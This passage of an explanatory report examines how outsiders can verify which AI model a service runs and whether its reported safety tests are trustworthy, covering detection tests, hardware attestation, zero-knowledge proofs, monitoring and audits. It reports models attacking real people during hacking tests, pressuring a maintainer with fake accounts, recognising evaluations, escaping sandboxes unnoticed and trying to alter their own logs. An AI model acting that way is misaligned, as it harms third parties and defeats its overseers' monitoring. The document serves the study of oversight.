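Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper method. Some services can return log probabilities, which show how likely each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) was according to the model. The researchers send the letter "x", ask for one token and record these numbers. Because the numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, they average them over many requests in each of two periods. They then check whether the two averages differ by more than they would if all the measurements had been divided between the periods at random.

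The new method was tested on 290 altered versions of five small models, some retrained on a single example. It distinguished the altered versions from the originals with an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test based on algebra questions. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with the new method and $332 with the algebra questions.

The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. They had no independent record of when the endpoints had actually changed, so the error rate is unknown. Of the companies they asked about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply. Nebius said that it makes changes regularly.

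The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware. It also needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) removes that requirement by using prompts for which a model gives two next tokens almost equal probability, so a slight change to the model can change which token it outputs. The researchers tried this on 131 endpoints.

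Both methods compare a service with its own past, so neither would detect a substitute model in place from the start. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the service with the advertised model. The auditor runs that model locally and calculates how surprising each returned answer would be if the model had written it. An honest provider's choice of temperature shifts all the scores together, so the method first corrects for this shift. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. The allowed number comes from running the advertised model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

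Among 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the advertised model, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. An auditor who tested the endpoint with that rate weekly would wrongly flag it three or four times a year. The researchers judged whether each endpoint served the advertised model from documentation and a brief test, so they would have counted a well-hidden substitution among the 26 as a false alarm.

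Researchers tested detection by mixing in real answers from other models. When one answer in ten came from a substitute model, 200 requests were enough to detect the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and setting. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took a few minutes on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models.

The previous release of the same model was much harder to detect. With short answers, the test caught it 33% or 42% of the time, depending on who served it. With long answers from the developer's own platform, the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even when the old release wrote a quarter of the answers. A company that quietly kept some customers on the old release might therefore go undetected.

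One provider openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones. By the manifest definition, this provider does run a different version, but the auditor couldn't tell from the test whether the prompt or the weights caused the difference. The auditor also needs a copy of the weights, so the method can't check closed models such as Claude.

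*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes an older method, which ranks each answer from the API among answers from a local copy of the claimed model. If both come from the same model, every rank should be equally likely. The test needs only one request per prompt and works with ordinary questions, which makes it harder for a dishonest operator to recognise it and answer with the right model. But Mei and colleagues' own adaptation of the test, recalibrated to tolerate the same honest variations, detected none of the 10% substitutions they tried.

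These tests are most useful together with a ledger. If an auditor detected a change on 10 June and the operator had filed no new version that week, the auditor could ask the operator to explain the discrepancy.

### A developer's signature and an outsider's rerun

Besides knowing which model is running, a reader of a model card needs to know whether that model produced the reported test result. Four kinds of evidence can support the claim that it did, each generally stronger than the one before.

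The weakest method is the developer's signature. The developer runs the test, records the score with the hashes of the manifest and the test data, and signs the file. The only added time is for signing, which took less than 5 milliseconds in *Laminator* (2024), an early system for verifiable model cards. The method works for a model of any size. It makes the developer answerable for the score, but readers have to trust that the developer ran the test at all.

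An outsider can instead rerun the test with the same questions and settings and compare the scores. This costs as much as the original test. At the $0.12 per 100,000 tokens that Schnabl and colleagues paid on a GPU, 500 questions of 1,000 tokens each would cost 60 cents. This method also has no size limit, if the developer grants access. The reader has to trust the outsider and, if the outsider used the developer's server, that the server ran the right model.

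An auditor's score will seldom match the developer's exactly. Three runs of the same 4-bit Llama model scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% on MMLU, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the differences to the random choice of words in the model's answers. If a developer claimed 52.6% and an auditor got 48.6%, the developer would not necessarily have cheated.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

Some processors have a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that other software on the machine can't read or alter. The chip hashes the program loaded there and signs the hash with a secret key. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, use this to attest test results for language models, with a processor from Intel and a GPU from NVIDIA:

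1. The processor hashes the testing program and starts it in the protected area.
2. Someone requests a test and sends a fresh random number, so the operator can't reuse an old result.
3. The program hashes the model and the test data as it loads them, runs the test and hashes the score.
4. The hardware signs all these hashes together with the random number.
5. A verifier checks the signatures, then compares the hashes with the ones on the model card.

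If the test data doesn't fit in the protected memory, the program hashes each record together with its position while reading the data, so the operator can't swap or reorder records partway through.

The largest model they tested was Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion parameters. Attestation lengthened its MMLU test from 7.73 to 7.93 minutes when the data fitted in protected memory, and from 7.80 to 8.78 minutes when it didn't. For a single answer, attestation raised the time from 15 to 43 seconds, mostly because the program had to hash the whole model first. For a conversation of 50 questions, the time rose only from 227 to 256 seconds. These figures leave out the overhead of using protected memory itself.

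Attestation adds negligible time for a small clinical model. *Laminator* attested the accuracy of a model with 12,290 parameters that predicts income from census data, and this added 34 milliseconds to a run of almost ten seconds. Its largest model had 14.7 million parameters. The COPD predictor also works on a table of patient data, so its developer could probably attest the AUROC of 0.78 with very little added time. The attestation would not show that the developer had chosen suitable patients for the test, but *Laminator* lets a trusted outsider certify the dataset separately.

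Attestation also helps when the developer and the auditor distrust each other. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the developer sends an encrypted model and the auditor sends encrypted questions. Neither sees the other's material, so the developer can't train on the questions. The result goes into a transparency log, and users can later get an attestation that their answers came from the audited model. The prototype ran without a GPU, was very slow, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as using an ordinary GPU.

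Their design lets a developer audit a compressed model and then deploy the original, with an attestation that the compressed model came from the original. The attestation doesn't show that the two behave alike, and the seven-point gap between them on MMLU is a good reason to record them as separate versions.

An attestation can cover more than the weights. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes one for a public agency that uses a language model to help assess grant applications. It binds each score to the model, the scoring rules, the prompt template and the application. An appeal board could then check that the agency had used its approved rules, and the agency wouldn't have to publish them for applicants to exploit. Bicakci notes that the attestation doesn't show the score was fair.

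### The TEE.fail attack

These attestations depend on the chip's key staying secret. In 2025, researchers disclosed an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server observes the encrypted traffic between its processor and memory and works out secrets from it. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), the attack extracted a key that Intel's system uses to certify attestations. An attacker with this key could produce convincing attestations for tests that never took place.

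*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic. Chantasantitam and colleagues used the same Intel technology but excluded physical attacks from their analysis, so their formal proof that operators can't forge results doesn't cover those attacks.

Attestation still protects well against a remote hacker or a dishonest customer of a cloud company, but much less well against whoever owns the building where the servers are kept. The largest AI developers run many of their own servers. A regulator could require developers to run important tests in a data centre that someone else controls. It could also ask for the same test on chips from two manufacturers, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest. A forger would then have to defeat both chips, although a flaw in either one could expose the model or the test questions.

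### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics rather than trust in the chip. The developer publishes a *commitment* to the weights, which works like a hash. The developer then runs the model on a test question and uses the record of the calculation to produce a proof that the committed weights gave the resulting answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. A reader still has to trust that the proof software has no serious bugs and that the commitment belongs to the model described on the card.

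Proofs used to be very slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a model with 7 billion parameters and found that a proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. The paper also proposes a faster method, in which the developer commits to every intermediate value but reveals only those along one path through the network. Checking then takes 12 milliseconds, but the developer has to reveal some of the weights.

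*NanoZK* (2026) splits a model into layers and proves each one separately, which keeps every proof under 4 kilobytes. The proving time still grows with the size of the attention step, where the model relates the words of a text to one another.

In April 2026 Bicakci called such proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. By November, *Sable* (2026) had proved answers from Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 32 billion. The proofs took 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token, 40 to 64 times less than zkLLM's, partly because *Sable* used a faster GPU. At that rate, a proof for 1,000 tokens would take about 15 to 24 seconds, and proofs for a test of 500 questions, at 1,000 tokens each, would take about two to three and a half hours.

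*Sable* does not yet hide the weights, so its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Another system, FlashProve, hides them and has proved answers from a much larger model at a similar speed per parameter in use, though only with texts of 1,024 tokens.

The systems also prove different things. zkLLM replaces some of the model's calculations with approximations, whereas *Sable* reproduces every rounding step. A proof about an approximate copy does not fully establish the identity of the model that customers use.

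### Audrey Tang's proposal

In August 2026 Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, combined several of these methods in a proposal for the most capable models. Tang's complaint was that "Model 4.5" today and "Model 4.5" tomorrow might be different models, and that outsiders can't confirm which one a company tested for its system card. Tang proposed three steps:

1. Each deployed snapshot of a model carries an identity hash in its name, and others can replay its answers exactly.
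2. The company runs the system card's tests in a trusted execution environment, which records complete transcripts, the hashes of the inputs and an attestation.
3. The company places an identical copy in escrow, to be released on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once public models are at least as capable in every risk area that the company tracks.

An identity hash would stop a company from changing a model under an old name and later denying it, if the hash covered the whole manifest. The replay is harder because outputs aren't perfectly repeatable. If they were, a single different word would reveal a substituted model without the statistical tests. Services choose words partly at random, so the company would have to record the random numbers behind each answer. The calculations vary too. Chauvin and colleagues note that servers process requests in groups, and that the other requests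 in a group can slightly alter a model's log probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, has published a way to prevent this. The replay would also need the same number formats and possibly the same type of chip.

An attested system-card run is feasible for a model of 8 billion parameters, but the design by Chantasantitam and colleagues assumes that the model fits on one GPU, and the most capable models don't. Some tests also involve human experts or live websites, and the hardware can attest only to the input that the program received. The transcript of each run would be complete, but the company could make ten attested runs and publish only the best unless an outside body counted the attempts. Transcripts of biological weapons tests would have to stay restricted.

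Escrow would eventually let outsiders check the hash against the model itself. Users who had saved their answers could replay them to find out whether that model had written them, which neither the hash nor the attested test could show. But the result might come years too late to help a patient the model had harmed. The escrow holder would also be a target for theft, and the company could delay release by arguing that public models had not yet caught up. A fixed release date would prevent that delay but might make the model public while it was still dangerous.

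Tang suggests zero-knowledge proofs for the period before release. Proving every answer would take a lot of computation, but random checks could be enough. Suppose the company signed each answer as it was sent, and an auditor later chose 30 at random and demanded proofs. If a substitute model had written one answer in ten, the auditor would have a 96% chance of choosing at least one substituted answer, for which the company could not produce a valid proof. At the speeds reported for *Sable*, 30 proofs of 1,000 tokens each would take 8 to 12 minutes for a model of 32 billion parameters.

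## Whether an authentic history is evidence of safety

A hospital that has checked every hash and signature in the COPD predictor's history still has to decide whether to use the model. Here, a model is safe if using it as its card describes is unlikely to cause serious harm. An authentic history supports the conclusion that the model is safe only with several further assumptions.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that justify moving from one to the other. A ledger can store the claims and the evidence, but someone has to supply the argument. To get from a clean history to a safe model, the argument needs seven premises:

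1. The entries are unaltered.
2. No entry is missing.
3. The entries describe the model in use.
4. The statements in the entries are true.
5. The tests measure the relevant danger.
6. Monitoring would catch what the tests miss, in time to prevent serious harm.
7. Someone with the authority to restrict or stop the model acts on a warning.

Outsiders who kept an earlier fingerprint of the ledger can detect an altered entry. Missing entries are harder to find, although missed deadlines and reports from patients reveal some of them. An attested test can tie a result to a particular model, as long as the hardware's keys are secure. An unaltered entry can still be wrong, and Allen and colleagues point out that a blockchain preserves recorded mistakes permanently.

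Small doubts about each premise add up. If each of the seven premises had a 95% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all of them hold would be 0.95⁷, or about 70%. The model might still be safe in the other 30% of cases, but its history would not be a good reason to think so.

### Tests and the relevant danger

The COPD predictor's AUROC measures how well the model ranks patients by risk. But the card warns that doctors may rely on the model too much, and a doctor who trusted a low score could miss signs that a patient was getting worse. A test on stored records involves no doctors, so it can't measure this danger. To measure it, a hospital would need to compare doctors' decisions with and without the model.

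Lohachab and colleagues cite a survey of 43 US health systems in which only 38% of those using models to sort patients by risk reported a high degree of success. Inaccurate models could be one reason, but a hospital can also fail to act on good predictions.

Choosing the right tests is harder for a general-purpose model than for an aircraft part, whose designer knows what it is supposed to do and can list the ways it might fail. Lee and colleagues explain that developers of large AI models discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and some only after release. Often there is also no agreed right answer to test against, so developers argue that the model is no worse than the people or software it would replace. This can be a weak standard. For example, if human assessors favoured certain firms when scoring bids for government contracts, an AI system that agreed with them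 would offer little reassurance.

A test can also reveal a danger it was not designed to measure. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found that Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people during tests of its hacking ability. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and it ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to models for general release. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

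In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. A model card that gave only the model's success rate at hacking would have left out the most important finding.

### Models that suspect a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It matters because a model could build up a long, authentic record of good results even if it behaves well only when it suspects a test.

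AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on AISI's findings, reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

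Mythos 5.2 correctly suspected that it was in a test, but the 96% figure does not show that it was certain or that the suspicion changed its behavior. If the model had the same suspicion in 96% of its ordinary work, the suspicion would not help it tell tests from real use. The figure comes from a single test, so it may not apply to others.

But it does make good behaviour in that test weaker evidence of safety. In 100 runs, only about four would contain no written suspicion of a test. If the model behaved well in all four, its true rate of bad behaviour when it doesn't suspect a test could still be as high as 53%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The model might also have suspected a test in some of those four runs without writing it down.

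A model's behaviour in tests can differ greatly from its behaviour in ordinary use. Suppose a model behaves badly in 0.1% of the runs it treats as tests and 2% of the runs it does not. If it treats 96% of test runs and 5% of ordinary runs as tests, it will behave badly in about 0.18% of test runs and 1.9% of ordinary runs, nearly eleven times as often. The model card could report the test rate correctly and still mislead a customer about the rate in ordinary use.

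cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that whether a real model has such a gap is a separate question. A model could notice every test and still behave the same way, as Anthropic asks of Claude in its guidelines. In Anthropic's audit, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A score of 6 or more means that tools for reading the model's internal activity linked its awareness to a concrete choice.

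A model that recognises a test might choose a harmless response, such as remarking that the scenario looks artificial. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. One way to find out would be to give the model each task in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that closely resembles ordinary work. A customer would learn much more from a card that gave both results than from a single score.

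Bad behaviour in a test is strong evidence of a fault even if the model thought nothing was real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault.

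Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could come from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. A ledger entry recording the better results would be accurate either way, but a hospital or bank should be reassured only if better training explains them.

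### Rare and irreversible harms

Monitoring can make up for weak tests if it catches a problem early enough. Suppose a fault in the COPD predictor seriously harms one patient in 100,000. A hospital that scores 600 patients a quarter would see its first case after about 42 years on average, so its reports would almost certainly show nothing. If a chat model answered a million medical questions a day and had a fault that caused serious harm at the same rate, it would harm about ten people a day. The company could notice the pattern quickly if it heard about the harm.

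The number of people harmed before the company stops the model is roughly the number harmed each day multiplied by the days the company takes to notice and act. At ten people a day for 30 days, that is 300 people. The company could refund all 300 if the fault had caused wrong charges on a bill, but if it had caused deaths, monitoring could protect only later users.

A single event, such as the release of a dangerous pathogen, can cause irreversible harm. A report after the event has almost no preventive value, so the important measure is the chance of blocking the harmful action before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats reversible and irreversible threats separately for a similar reason, and it distinguishes later review of a model's activity from measures that block an action immediately. Anthropic argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from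 either kind of threat in its internal use of models, but it lists undetected evaluation awareness among the limitations of its assessment.

AISI's December findings give some idea of how well a monitor can catch an AI agent misbehaving. The researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can reach and do, while a monitor watched the agent's actions but not its written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the model's refusals, which made up 64% of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there.

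These conditions were artificial. 凤凰网 notes that AISI tested a pre-release version without its safeguards, and that the monitor caught nearly every attempt that needed the most complicated steps. Monitors that also read an agent's reasoning have more evidence, but this advantage may be shrinking. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take the student about six minutes.

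In the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties are weakening faster than they expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against behaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

Agents may also interfere with the records. OpenAI reported that some of its agents had tried to alter logs of their own activity and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their reasoning remained readable, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that any agent had successfully altered its reasoning. Neither an agent nor the people who run it should be able to edit the log used to compile its monitoring report.

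An incident can go unnoticed even in a complete and unaltered log if no one looks in the right place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic announced three incidents on 30 July 2026. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it discovered a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

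Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those more closely. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The wider search is reassuring, though it would have missed any incident whose transcript lacked the signs the first scan looked for.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release can't be the main means of control. It recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them live, handling incidents and renewing permission regularly. A hospital could start with 100 patients and require a new approval before adding more, which would limit the number of people an undiscovered fault could harm. Staged release gives much less protection against a harm that needs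 to happen only once, since it could happen in the first stage.

### Warnings that companies did not act on

In August 2025 xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, published a safety framework in which it said it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that one week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% on MASK. xAI said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding.

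Gallagher replies that a loss of control is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on a user's behalf, as coding models do. Her account draws on the Midas Project's tracking, but xAI's explanation concerns only whether the limit applied. A ledger would have recorded the limit, the score and the release accurately and in order. It would have given customers a good reason to question xAI, but it would not have stopped the release.

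A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had a similar cause. OpenAI rated this coding model, released in February 2026, as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. Its own framework appeared to require safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. On page 29 of the safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear. No independent party had the authority to settle the question before the release.

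A plan filed in advance should state which models its limits cover and who settles disputes about them. If the company settles them, a limit will hold only as long as the company is willing to lose money by keeping to it.

Strict limits can also create pressure to underestimate a danger. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." A model that crossed a threshold could have forced the company to slow down while its competitors continued. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause if it could not meet its own thresholds. A clean record under a strict rule isn't automatically more convincing, because the consequences of a warning can affect whether anyone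 issues it.

Organisations do sometimes act quickly. After the July incident, AISI published a report, stopped giving models internet access by default in its hacking tests, and strengthened its sandboxes and monitoring. But AISI only had to change its own tests, whereas xAI would have had to delay a product.

### Traceability and trust

Supporters of these ledgers differ in how much they claim for them. *Blockchain as a Platform for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency* (Akther, Arobee and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious claims. It proposes recording a model's inputs, settings and decisions on a blockchain, so that auditors can find errors and biases and the public has reason to trust the results. FICO has a narrower aim and uses its ledger mainly to hold its own staff accountable for following the company's standard.

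Lohachab and colleagues claim only that their framework makes a card's history traceable and helps with a preliminary assessment of a model. They write that it is "not a mechanism for certifying safety".

In their survey, Allen and colleagues list "Transparent AI=Trustworthy AI" as a misconception. They argue that a record of the data a developer used does not prove that the developer used it. Even if the record were correct, the data alone would not determine how the model behaves, because the training method and the computers also affect it. Training usually involves chance as well, so an auditor who repeated it would get different weights and could not confirm the originals. An auditor who had the weights would still have no generally effective way to find a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave on certain inputs.

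Records of individual answers have a similar weakness. Allen and colleagues write that blockchains "make transactions transparent, not reasoning." Suppose a blockchain entry states that the COPD predictor gave a patient a 7% risk of a flare-up. The entry alone does not prove that the predictor produced the number. An attestation could prove that, but the patient's true risk might still be much higher than 7%.

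Akther and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They accept that large neural networks remain hard to interpret even when their decisions are well recorded, and suggest storing an explanation from other software with each decision. But a stored explanation can be wrong, and the ledger would preserve it just as well as a correct one.

These objections do not refute the narrower claims. Allen and colleagues agree that a published hash lets people confirm that they have downloaded an unmodified model, and they do not deny that a ledger can show who approved a card. The remaining disagreement is about whether such records make models safer indirectly, by making developers more careful.

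Whether an authentic history is evidence of safety depends largely on whether anyone punishes carelessness. Google could penalise Symantec for what the public logs revealed, but outsiders could not make clinical trial sponsors submit their overdue results. Allen and colleagues ask for case studies that show how transparency affects the people who use and develop models. Lohachab and colleagues tested whether the ledger worked, but did not measure whether hospitals chose better models or patients had fewer flare-ups.

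### How much a clean history should change a reader's mind

A clean history can be weak evidence of safety, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a hospital is considering a model, and 90% of models like it are safe. A history is clean if it contains no failed tests, serious incidents or overdue reports. Safe models have a clean history 95% of the time, because even a safe model occasionally has one of these problems. Unsafe models have a clean history 80% of the time, because the usual tests miss most of their faults.

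By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a model with a clean history is safe is:

(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.80) = 0.855 / 0.935 = 91.4%

The clean history has raised the hospital's confidence by only 1.4 percentage points. If independent tests exposed many more of the faults, so that only 30% of unsafe models kept a clean history instead of 80%, the hospital's confidence would rise to 0.855 / 0.885, or 96.6%. The table gives the same calculation for 1,000 models.

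| | Usual tests | With independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, clean history | 855 | 855 |
| Unsafe, clean history | 80 | 30 |
| Safe, problem on record | 45 | 45 |
| Unsafe, problem on record | 20 | 70 |
| Chance of being safe with a clean history | 91.4% | 96.6% |
| Chance of being safe with a problem on record | 69.2% | 39.1% |

A recorded problem changes the estimate much more than a clean history does. Under the usual tests, a recorded problem lowers the chance that the model is safe from 90% to about 69%, so a hospital can learn more by looking for a single contradiction or overdue report than by counting clean reports.

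Protecting records is most worthwhile when they contain results that a developer would want to hide, so the ledger's own contribution depends on the quality of the tests. Suppose developers could edit their records and erased the recorded problem for half of the unsafe models that had one. Under the usual tests, 90 unsafe models would then look clean instead of 80, and a model that looked clean would have a 90.5% chance of being safe. Preventing the edits would raise that chance by only about one percentage point. With independent tests, 65 unsafe models would look clean instead of 30, and the chance would be 92.9%. Preventing the edits would then raise it by almost four points.

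Several clean reports are stronger evidence than one only if an unsafe model could pass one and fail another. If four quarterly reports were independent, and each came out clean for 95% of safe models and 80% of unsafe ones, four clean reports would raise the hospital's confidence to 94.7%. But if an unsafe model passes because every report uses the same unsuitable measure, or because the model recognises every test, the later reports add almost nothing.

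The 90%, 95% and 80% figures are assumptions, and nobody has measured them for real models. A hospital that initially gave the model a 50% chance of being safe would raise that to only 54% after seeing a clean history under the usual tests. The example is more useful for comparing kinds of evidence than for deciding whether a particular model is safe.

### Frontier AI auditing

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues set out a plan for getting this kind of independent evidence about the most capable models. They define *frontier AI auditing* as outsiders rigorously checking developers' safety and security claims and evaluating their systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors could examine a model's internals, read records of management decisions and interview staff.

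An audit of this kind would address the last three premises more directly than a ledger can. Auditors could choose their own tests and measures instead of accepting the company's, and could check whether monitoring works and whether managers have acted on earlier warnings. They would look at the whole company, because a model can cause harm before its release. The plan covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

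Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can comment mainly on a particular system. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors get more confidential information, take less on trust and look more broadly at the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

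An outside assessment can be quite limited. Writing for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report. They relied solely on that report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process. They expect different terms in future, since Anthropic has announced greater access for independent evaluators.

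A ledger entry reading "reviewed by METR" would be true, but readers could not judge the review's value without knowing the audit's level, the access the auditors had and any right of veto. An entry for an audit should therefore include these details. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when the main assumptions behind them stop holding. A ledger could help by marking an audit as out of date whenever the developer files a new model version.

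Gallagher objects that auditing is not enough if the standards are weak. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework it wrote for California's law, because the framework is thin and easy to satisfy. Companies don't write the accounting rules for their own financial audits. In the United States, an independent board writes them under a federal regulator's supervision. Brundage and colleagues' plan partly meets the objection, since auditors would also apply regulations and the industry's best practices. But best practice may be poor in a young industry. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute developing the means for such audits, and so has an interest in demand for them.

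### Evidence after harm

A record can be very useful for explaining harm even if it does little to predict it. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), based partly on 25 interviews with experts, treats incident investigation as one of three parts of overseeing AI, along with audits before release and monitoring during use.

Consider again the invented hospital whose report of 12 April 2027 gave an AUROC of 0.71, just below the limit of 0.72. On 15 May its safety committee decided to keep using the COPD predictor and to ask doctors to look more closely at patients with low predicted risks. Suppose that in June a patient with a low predicted risk dies after a flare-up. An investigator could use the ledger as follows:

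| Question | What the ledger shows | What the investigator still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew about the low result? | The hospital filed it on 12 April, and the committee responded to it on 15 May | Which managers and doctors had heard about it |
| Did the committee meet its deadline? | Yes, by two days | How carefully it considered the result |
| Did the hospital carry out the decision? | No entry confirms that anyone told the doctors | Whether someone told them without recording it |
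| Who was responsible for the model? | The committee chose to keep using it, and a named account had approved its card | How the law divides responsibility between the hospital and the developer |
| Did the model contribute to the death? | The version that the hospital had registered | What the doctor saw, and whether earlier treatment would have saved the patient |

The ledger would be especially useful if somebody's account contradicted it. If the hospital claimed in July that it had received no warning before the death, the April entry would disprove this. If the developer had told other hospitals that no customer had reported a problem, an investigator could compare the date of that statement with the date of the report. The ledger would also show a missed deadline.

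An entry shows that an account submitted a report, but it doesn't prove that committee members knew what the report said, since a busy member might not have opened it. Requiring each member to sign the decision would strengthen the evidence, because a member who had signed a document quoting the 0.71 could hardly claim not to know about it.

The entries could also protect the committee. Chance could explain an AUROC of 0.71, but after a death, a result below the limit looks like an obvious warning. A dated explanation would show that the committee had considered this uncertainty before anyone died and had not invented it as an excuse.

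Records can help to divide responsibility even when they are reviewed late. Anthropic established from its old transcripts that all four incidents it found took place in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. An investigator could then examine separately the partner's set-up, Anthropic's supervision and the model's behaviour once it had reached real systems. Anthropic was also able to notify everyone affected, including those in the January incident.

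Fear of such investigations could make people write less down. If a committee expects lawyers to read its reasons, it may record only that it "considered the report", which would be of little use to an investigator. The hospital could reduce this risk by requiring every decision to record the result, the uncertainty, the options and the reason for the choice. The committee could still discuss the matter elsewhere and file a bland summary, but leaving out the reason would then visibly break the hospital's rule.
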